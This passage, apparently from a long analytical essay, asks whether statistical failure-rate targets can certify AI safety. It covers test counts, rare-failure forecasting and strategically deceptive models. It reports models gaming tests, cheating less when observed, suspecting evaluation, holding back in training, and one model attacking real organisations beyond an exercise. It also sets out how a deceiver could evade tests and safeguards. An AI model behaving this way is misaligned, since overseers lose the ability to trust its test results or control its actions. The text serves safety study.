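Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and tests can reveal 80 of them. If each round of fixes removes half of the remaining detectable flaws, fewer than one of those is left after seven rounds. The tests then find almost nothing, but the model still has the 20 flaws they can't reveal.

Training can also hide a flaw without fixing it. The easiest way to stop bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but developers often can't tell whether this fixes the cause or only teaches the model to pass the test. Gillen argued that reading the model's written reasoning would help less than it seems, because a model may not reason about a conflicting goal until it has a realistic chance of pursuing it.

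In the comments, readers raised several objections:

- **The AI could report problems halfway.** It might notice its goals starting to shift while it still wanted to help, and warn its developers. Gillen agreed that this could happen when the change was gradual, but expected many changes to be sudden. Another commenter pointed out that people often lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison and said that overseers could sometimes catch such a process.
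- **Correction only has to win on balance.** If people and AI together remove more error than they add, the process converges, and a more capable AI can do more of the work. Gillen answered that the limit was people's ability to correct course, not the amount of work. He added that the flaws a nearly aligned AI would fix by itself were never the dangerous ones.

Gillen also accepted the argument that every repair improves the odds a little, but he thought the gains would level off quickly. He had persuaded Harms of at least some of his case before publishing it.

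He concluded that the approach is almost certain to fail. He based this on imagining many flaws that would pass every test, and admitted that looking for such flaws could make him overestimate the danger. The ship example is good evidence that passing every test is not enough, but it doesn't show how many dangerous flaws would remain in a real model.

### Drift and correction over generations

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each AI helps to build the next, and *e* measures how far an AI's values are from what its overseers want. Nobody has such a scale, so the units are arbitrary. Each generation removes a fraction *r* of the error it inherits and adds new drift *d*:

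next error = (1 − r) × e + d

If *r* is positive, the error settles at *d*/*r*, where each generation removes as much error as it adds (*r* × *e* = *d*). If *r* is zero, the error grows by *d* every generation without limit. If *r* is negative, perhaps because each AI protects and strengthens its wrong goals, the error grows faster and faster. The table starts from no error and adds one unit of drift per generation.

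| Fraction removed | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 5.0 | Settles at 5 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 18.5 | Settles at 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| −5% | 12.6 | 209 | No limit |

Even with a positive *r*, correction can fail if the basin has an edge, a level of error beyond which the AI stops accepting correction. Suppose the edge is at 10. With 20% correction, the chain settles at 5, but with 5% it crosses the edge in the 14th generation. A single bad generation could also push a chain over the edge. If a chain that had settled at 5 added eight units of drift in a generation instead of the usual one, its error would jump to 12.

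In effect, Gillen argues that *r* differs between kinds of flaw. Suppose half of the drift is visible and developers remove 20% of the accumulated visible error each generation, while nobody detects the other half. The visible error settles at 2.5, so test results look steady. The hidden error grows by half a unit per generation, and the total error passes 10 in the 16th generation.

Even in the favourable case, the result is weaker than the threshold theorem. In the theorem, each added level of redundancy squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold, but doubling *r* only halves the remaining error. If the error settles above zero, it would probably leave a roughly constant hazard rate, which makes an eventual catastrophe almost certain. To reduce the hazard towards zero, developers would have to keep *r* positive and make *d* smaller with each generation.

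### Evidence that could settle it

To estimate *r*, one team could train a known flaw into a small model, and a second team, unaware of the flaw, could use that model to help build a successor, and so on for several generations. A large flaw would give a clearer answer than a small one. With no initial error, the error after ten generations would be 4.5, 8 or 10 units in the first three rows of the table, and measurement noise could easily hide the difference between the last two. With an initial error of 20 units, it would be about 7, 20 or 30.

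Some of the planted flaws should appear only in conditions that the second team cannot test. If the chain removed the visible flaws but not these hidden ones, Gillen would be right about the models in the experiment. If it removed both, that would support Christiano and Harms. Researchers could also plant larger and larger flaws until the models stopped helping to remove them, which would show roughly where the edge of the basin is.

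Developers could test whether flaws shared by the checkers set a floor on the failure rate by adding checkers one at a time and seeing whether the rate keeps falling. They could also use Hagar's measure and record what each tenfold cut in failures costs. If the cost rises steeply, they are probably nearing the floor.

By October 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms, almost nobody had tried experiments like these, and Harms's proposal had led to essentially no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers. Results from small models might not carry over to superhuman ones, which could understand their own training far better. A planted flaw may also be easier to remove than one that arose by accident, so these experiments would probably overestimate *r*.

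## Testing whether a system meets its target

Error correction, independent checks and better training might all lower a failure rate, but a regulator also needs evidence that the rate is as low as the developer says. The most direct evidence is a long run of trials without a failure, though even that supports only a limited claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees such a run can reject any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that the tester cannot reject satisfies

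(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Claiming a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7, so the tester needs about 4.7 billion trials in total, with no other failures. For 99% confidence with no failures, the 3 becomes 4.6.

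The rule requires even more testing when a risk budget covers a whole fleet. If society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over *N* actions, the limit per action is 1/(1,000*N*), and showing that a system meets it takes 3,000 × *N* actions without a catastrophe. Developers would have to test the system for 3,000 times its entire planned use. A fleet of 10 million copies intended to run for ten years would need 30,000 years of testing with every copy running.

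Restricting access makes the test much easier. In the earlier example with few dangerous actions and an independent check, the model could make one dangerous error per 46 million dangerous actions and still meet the target. Showing that it is this reliable takes about 138 million trials without an error, which a developer might manage in simulation. To show that the check misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 errors, the developer would also need to feed it about 3,000 errors and see it stop every one.

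### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

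They also checked whether developers could save time by tracking how fast the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but takes little time to test. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. They thought this was little help for flight software, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

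AI agents are closer to the exception because a developer can copy them cheaply and run them in simulated offices or laboratories. Ten million copies taking 1,000 actions a day would finish three billion actions in about seven hours. Judging the results is harder. If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, people have 300,000 false alarms to check. If it misses half of the real failures, the test needs twice as many actions as the rule of three requires. And if the judge and the agent overlook the same kind of failure, running more trials won't reveal it.

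*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, compared driverless cars with human drivers in the United States, who had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night, about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

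Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March. At its pace of over four million miles a week, it would have passed the benchmark's 275 million around the start of July. The benchmark requires those miles to be free of deaths, but Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. On that combined measure, its cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but weaker evidence about deaths alone. For AI, too, good evidence about moderate harms will probably arrive long before any about catastrophes.

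### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian calculation also includes what engineers knew before the test. They use that knowledge to assign a prior probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities after every trial.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed what happens when engineers start with almost no opinion. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

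t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure. For its owners to be 99.9% sure that it won't fail in the next ten years, it would need to have already run for almost 10,000 years without failing.

Engineers usually have an opinion about a system's safety before testing it. Suppose they are 90% sure that it has no dangerous flaw. The table shows how likely a flaw still is after a test with no failures, depending on how often the flaw would cause a failure.

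| Failure rate if the flaw exists | Before testing | After 1 million clean trials | After 10 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10% | 3.9% | 0.0005% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.9% |

A million trials without a failure are good evidence against a flaw that causes a failure once in 100,000 trials, but almost no evidence against one that does so once in a billion. Passing the test therefore barely changes the engineers' confidence that the system has no very rare flaws.

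If the engineers don't know how often a flaw would strike, they can assume the worst case, a flaw that strikes about once in *n* trials. A more frequent flaw would probably have appeared in the test, and a rarer one would do less harm. The chance of failure on the next trial is then at most about 0.04/*n*, compared with 1/*n* for someone with no prior opinion. Being 90% sure that the system is flawless therefore reduces the number of clean trials needed by a factor of 25, so reaching one in a billion on this measure takes 40 million instead of a billion.

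This benefit depends on having a good reason for the 90% confidence. In aviation, engineers justify it through a long process of tracing each requirement to code and tests. Large AI models don't go through such a process, and nobody has built one that is immune to jailbreaks, so 90% confidence that a model is flawless would be hard to defend. At 10% confidence, the worst-case figure is about 1.1/n, which is no better than having no opinion.

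### Many prompts or many answers

A language model's answers are partly random, so a tester can increase the number of trials by asking the same question repeatedly. Safety benchmarks typically collect only one to three answers per prompt, but a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the twentieth try. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected many more answers to each of about 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, with different amounts of randomness. Models with similar scores on the usual shallow test had substantially different failure rates when sampled repeatedly.

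Repeating the same prompts reveals little about prompts outside the set, though, so the number of independent situations tested matters more than the number of answers. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always makes a model misbehave. If a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random and asks each a million times, there is a 90% chance that none of the billion answers comes from a bad prompt. The tester would then use the rule of three to infer a failure rate below 3 in a billion, when the real rate is 1 in 10,000.

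### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses this measurement in a four-step method to estimate risks in deployments far larger than the test.

1. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer directly, even if it is one in a trillion.
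2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as the query gets more dangerous.
3. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries above the score) = *a* × score + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
4. Extend the line. The worst of *n* queries should have a score of about −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability.

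Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10^6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^4) chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Power of ten | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
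| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The tester would probably see no harmful answers in the first 1,000 queries, but could still forecast that a larger deployment would include queries that often produce harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

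The average error across these sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

Many different answers can be harmful, so the probability of one specific answer is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to these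 questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Deployed models answer billions of queries, and Jones and colleagues could not check forecasts at that scale. They also drew the test and simulated deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The method would be harder to use for agents, because harm can depend on hundreds of steps and nobody can determine its probability from a single answer.

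### Failures of a kind the test never contains

A straight line through the highest scores works only if the most dangerous queries in deployment resemble those in the test. Suppose a rare kind of input makes up a fraction ε of everything the model receives. The chance that a test of *M* inputs misses it while a deployment of *N* inputs includes it is

(1 − ε)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a model that will probably comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. By the formula, the chance that the test contains none and the deployment contains at least one is about 99%. The test is unlikely to contain any given kind of input much rarer than one in a million, but the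 deployment will almost certainly contain every kind more common than one in a billion.

If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecasting method that uses only the common prompts can succeed. This problem is different from ordinary bad luck in sampling.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that Jones and colleagues' forecasting method also fails on real data. They took user-written prompts labeled as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the second set was only about eight times as large.

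Their mathematical analysis separates three sources of error. When the line is fitted the usual way, random noise tends to make the forecast too high. If the highest scores follow a curve, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test leaves out a kind of input, the forecast is too low, which is the dangerous direction.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model rather than improving the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the mock deployment. Training could also make failures more predictable by making the model more dangerous on ordinary inputs, so they allowed only changes that lowered an input's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared error of the forecast fell about 60-fold.

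A model that fails predictably is easier to regulate, and this training also lowered the worst-case risk. But the model can learn from rare kinds of input only if the large training set includes them, so the method probably helps little with a danger that nobody thought to collect examples of.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach breaks one rare event into several more common ones. Ordinary sampling needs roughly 10 million trials to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. *Subset simulation*, a method from structural engineering, first finds the 10% of inputs that come closest to failure, then samples more inputs like those and finds the closest 10% again. Each stage has a probability of 1 in 10, so five stages together reach 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 trials per stage, they need only 100,000 trials in total.

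The engineer has to measure how close an input is to causing a failure. For a bridge, the measure might be the stress on a beam, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a measure based on the internal activity of a safety model, Llama Guard, to estimate how often jailbreaks would succeed when a small share of users were attackers. When at least one in 1,000 users was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%.

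The researchers needed labelled examples of successful jailbreaks to build the measure. A tester who has never seen a particular catastrophic failure has no examples of it from which to measure closeness. An input can also lead to disaster without passing through the region defined as dangerous.

### Whether verification is mathematically intractable

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of trials. The paper claims that checking whether a capable AI is safe is coNP-complete, even if the standard allows a small error rate. For problems in this class, a single counterexample proves the answer is no, but nobody knows a method that can always confirm a yes quickly. Yao concludes that a standard of one in a billion is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system.

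The proof starts with a logical formula with *m* variables, each true or false, and constructs an AI that receives the *m* values as input. The AI acts safely if the values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. It is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and checking this is coNP-complete. If the formula is ever false, the AI fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs. A tester who has to enforce an error limit below 2⁻ᵐ must therefore distinguish an AI that never fails from one that fails on a single input.

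The proof assumes that the error limit is below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of binary input variables, so it supports a much weaker claim than the conclusion. With 29 variables, 2⁻ᵐ is about 1.9 in a billion, so the proof covers a limit of one in a billion, but a developer could test all 537 million possible inputs. With 30 variables, 2⁻ᵐ is below one in a billion, and the proof no longer covers that limit. A ten-character prompt contains about 80 bits, each equivalent to one variable. The proof covers the far stricter limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per action only for inputs of up to 55 bits, or about seven characters.

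For longer inputs, a tester can sample at random. After three billion trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, no matter how many inputs are possible. Finding the exact failure rate may still be intractable, but a regulator can usually accept a statistical answer. The proof also concerns the worst case, showing that some AI systems are hard to verify, but developers might be able to build others that are easier to verify.

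Yao replies that the worst case is the right one to study, because a powerful AI with the wrong goals would search for the situations its testers missed. This is a serious objection to random testing, since the inputs in use would no longer resemble the tested sample. But it depends on the AI's goals and its ability to find those situations, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

### Comparing a test result with a target

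Testers can also create situations that tempt an agent to misbehave, then count how often it does. For example, an agent that cheats on 10 of 1,000 tasks designed to make cheating easy has a 1% failure rate on those tasks.

This rate is per task, so it should be compared with per-task limits. At 100 actions per task, the four-class sample budget allows serious but reversible failures in one task per million and irreversible ones in 2.7 tasks per 10¹⁵. The agent's 1% rate is 10,000 times the first limit and about 3.7 trillion times the second.

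The second gap is weak evidence about the danger, because cheating on a task is not a catastrophe. Most cheating would probably fall into one of the milder classes of failure, and the limit for trivial failures is about 1% of tasks.

The test also differs from ordinary work because every task in it gave the agent an easy chance to cheat. The failure rate in ordinary work is the failure rate on tasks that offer such a chance, multiplied by the share of tasks that offer one. If only one ordinary task in 10,000 did, the agent would cheat in one task per million, which is the limit for serious but reversible failures. Without knowing that share, a regulator cannot tell from the test whether the agent meets a target.

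With the frequency, provoking failure becomes an efficient way to test. If dangerous situations make up a fraction *q* of tasks and the limit per task is *L*, the rule of three requires about

3 × q / L

clean trials within those situations. For a limit of one in a billion and situations that arise in one task per million, that is 3,000 trials instead of three billion. If they arise in one task per 1,000, it is three million.

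Testers can reduce testing this way only if their list of dangerous situations is complete. If they overlook one that arises in one task per ten million, and the model always fails in it, the true failure rate is 100 times the limit even though the model passed every test. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a staged situation as in a real one.

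## Whether failure rates apply to an AI that deceives strategically

An AI that deceives strategically behaves well only while it expects to be checked, which violates the assumption that a model acts the same way in tests as in real work.

### The objection

Using a failure rate to predict future failures assumes that failures are random draws from a stable distribution. If a pump fails once in 1,000 starts on a test rig, engineers expect roughly the same rate in a factory, because the pump works the same way in both places. A deceptive AI chooses when to fail. It could pass any number of tests, with a measured failure rate of zero, and then fail in every copy at once when failing would best serve its goals.

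Testers who try enough inputs will eventually find one that triggers an accidental flaw, even if every copy of the AI shares that flaw. But more testing doesn't help against a system that behaves well whenever a tester might be watching.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean test record is worth:

odds of deception after testing = odds before × (chance that a deceptive system passes ÷ chance that a safe system passes)

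Clean trials are evidence that a system is safe rather than deceptive only if a deceptive system would sometimes have failed them. Suppose a safe model would pass every trial, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that their model is deceptive. If a deceptive model would fail one trial in 1,000 on average, 5,000 clean trials cut the chance of deception to about 0.007%. If it would never fail, the chance stays at 1% however many trials the model passes.

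A clean test record can be evidence that a model is deceptive. Suppose a safe model makes an honest mistake on average once in 1,000 trials, while a deceptive model takes extra care during tests and makes none. The safe model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a mistake. If the chance that a model is deceptive was 1% before testing, a clean run raises it to 2.7%.

The objection is weaker if the AI can't tell tests from real work, because it then risks exposure whenever it misbehaves. If it thinks a situation is 90% likely to be a test, misbehaving is worthwhile only if it would gain more than nine times as much from success as it would lose from exposure. So it would behave well in most everyday work. But it might still misbehave when it had enough to gain, and testers find such situations the hardest to stage convincingly.

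### How other fields treat deliberate harm

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in 1986, when they left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of their safety goals because they had no basis for measuring those risks. They said they intended to keep the risks at their existing level, which they considered very low.

American nuclear plants have separate security rules. The NRC describes a *design basis threat*, a group of attackers with certain training and weapons and possibly help from an insider. Operators must be able to defeat this group however unlikely an attack is, and inspectors check this with mock attacks. Similarly, the FAA requires cockpit doors to withstand a blow of 300 joules, whatever the chance of a hijacking.

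Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. They measure security by how much computation an attack would take. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, however determined the attacker is, though someone may find a faster method.

Even deliberate harm can have a fairly stable rate. Insurers can predict burglaries reasonably well because thousands of burglars make separate decisions. In a fleet running one deceptive model, the copies' decisions are not separate and they could all cause harm at once, so a year without harm is little reason to expect another.

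### How often models suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, published findings on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

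The 96% figure counts every episode in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it did not conclude that it was or change its behaviour. No matching figure exists for real use. If the model considered the possibility just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion would not help it distinguish tests from real use.

Testing can still be useful if a deceptive model recognizes the possibility of a test in 96% of test episodes. If it misbehaved in the other 4%, 100 episodes would expose it with a probability of about 98%. But a more patient deceiver would also hold back in most of that 4%, because few test episodes offer anything worth the risk.

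*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines a more demanding measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complained that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

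*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that the evaluation awareness of Chinese models had risen from near zero to close to American levels in a few months.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The clearest sign of a model behaving better under observation comes from a small experiment, done in a couple of days, that its author called very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

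OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for a correct and an incorrect purpose. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

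A model can also cause real harm because it believes it is in a simulation. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.2, a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

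Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

These results show that failure rates measured in tests can be too high as well as too low. None of them shows a model behaving well for months in order to betray its developers later. But a model that cheats less when it knows someone is measuring has one of the abilities a strategic deceiver would need.

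### What developers and testers concluded

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

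METR reviewed several of these judgements. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have improved some of the analysis. The review of the August rating, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had a weaker basis. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested only minor changes.

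OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its audits that look for bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Hsu and Arnesen wrote that the company was starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

Monitoring also has problems. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warned that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate models. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), added that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, Google and OpenAI each acknowledged that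 a recent model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. This is sensible, because otherwise a model could excuse any failed test by reasoning that way. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

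Google DeepMind tried to avoid the problem by showing that a model is not capable of deceiving its overseers. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can infer facts about its situation and reason about getting around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in real use. The researchers made this argument for the Gemini models of the time. It is fairly strong for weak models, but it no longer applies once a model passes. A capable model might also fail on purpose, so developers need separate evidence that it is trying.

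### A probability for each trained model

A failure rate could still apply to strategic deception if it measured the probability per training run instead of per action. A regulator would ask how likely it is that a training run produced a deceptive model. Deception would then count once per model, however many copies run. An earlier example set a limit of 1 in 40,000 per model for a dangerous shared flaw, and the same limit could cover deception.

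The probability that a training run produces a deceptive model matches the danger better, but it is very hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that this probability is below one in 40,000 would take about 120,000 runs with no deceptive models. A company that has trained 20 models, none of them deceptive, can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. That bound assumes the company's checks would catch every deceptive model. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 28%.

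As with accidental flaws, successive models are not independent trials, and the share that turn out deceptive might range from almost none to almost all, depending on the training recipe. Researchers could train thousands of small models and count the deceptive ones, but small models may lack the abilities that make deception worthwhile for a larger model.

The unit is still useful for setting a limit because it stops a developer from presenting a billion clean actions by one model as a billion pieces of evidence that the model is honest.

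### Assuming the worst about every permitted error

Another fix is to accept that the system may choose its errors and to limit the damage they can do. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error in their debate-based safety case because they have no good way to predict where the training signal will fail or what the resulting errors will do. They then examine separately how the agent could cause harm through false research, malicious code or escape from the datacentre.

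The sample budget with four classes allows trivial failures that cost $1.8 billion a year at $5 each. But if each agent can spend up to $100 on one action, a deceptive fleet could raise the total to $36.5 billion with the same number of failures. It could also aim all the failures at one bank on the same afternoon, which might do far more damage than the same losses would do separately. Developers therefore need a limit on what all the copies can do together, such as a cap on the fleet's total payments per hour.

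The error rate in such a calculation cannot come from ordinary tests, because a deceptive agent could make few errors during testing and many more afterwards. Something has to enforce the limit regardless of what the agent wants, such as a spending cap that the agent cannot change.

Buhl and colleagues would enforce the error rate by continuing to train the agent while it works and judging every action by the same standard as before. The agent then faces the same pressure to be honest in use as in training, so it gains nothing by recognising a test. But a model could hold back during training, leaving out strategies that it doesn't want its trainers to reinforce. The researchers therefore want *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up large rewards in this way. They suggest several possible sources:

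- A second model could predict how much reward the untried strategies would bring.
- Developers could collect many answers from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate what the trained model should be able to do.
- They could train one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the opponent's score didn't fall much, it probably had not been holding back.

None of these is reliable yet. One attraction is that developers would not have to define scheming, which is vague. They would only need to show that the model had tried hard enough to earn its reward.

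This repair answers the objection most directly, but it works only in a low-stakes setting. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, developers again need evidence that the model isn't pretending to be aligned.

### A degree of belief

Informed people can also use the number to express how confident they are that a model is honest, based on how developers trained it and what its internal activity shows. Anthropic's "very low" and "low" are judgements of this kind, but a target would need figures instead of words.

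Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive. They then run a check on its internals that catches 90% of deceivers and wrongly flags 2% of safe models. If the model passes, the chance of deception falls to about 0.5%. Passing four such checks would bring it below 1 in 40,000 if the checks were independent. But if 1% of deceivers would escape every check because of a shared blind spot, the estimate can't fall below about 1 in 1,900, however many checks are added.

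To estimate the 90%, researchers could deliberately train deceptive models and see whether a separate team finds them. But these models, like other planted flaws, may be easier to deal with than ones that arise by accident.

Training a model to pass a check can also reduce the check's value. The reliability engineer who wrote for MIRI warned that this can turn an evident failure, such as a flat tyre, into a hidden one, such as a flat spare. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive and a test catches half of all deceptive models. Passing the test lowers that chance to 5.3%. If training on the test reduces the share it catches to 1%, passing lowers the chance only to 9.9%. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training.

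A degree of belief becomes more useful in combination with strong safeguards. The risk from deception is roughly

chance that the model is a deceiver × chance that a deceiver gets past the safeguards

If the first is 0.5%, the second must also be at most 0.5% to meet a limit of 1 in 40,000. Developers can test the second by having people or another AI attack the safeguards, much as the NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants. But 600 failed attacks would not show that the chance is below 0.5%, because the rule of three assumes random sampling and a deceiver would pick its best plan. If the attackers find even one plan that works, the AI might use that plan every time. The attackers also need to be about as capable as the AI, which would be hard to arrange for a superhuman system.

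### Systems that deceive only sometimes

A model may deceive in some runs and not in others, or conceal its behaviour imperfectly. Failure rates then keep some meaning. Let *c* be the fraction of failures that a model suppresses during tests but not in real use. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the rule of three becomes

failure rate in use < 3 / ((1 − c) × n)

The table shows how many clean trials a developer would need to claim a rate below one in a million.

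| Failures suppressed in tests | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
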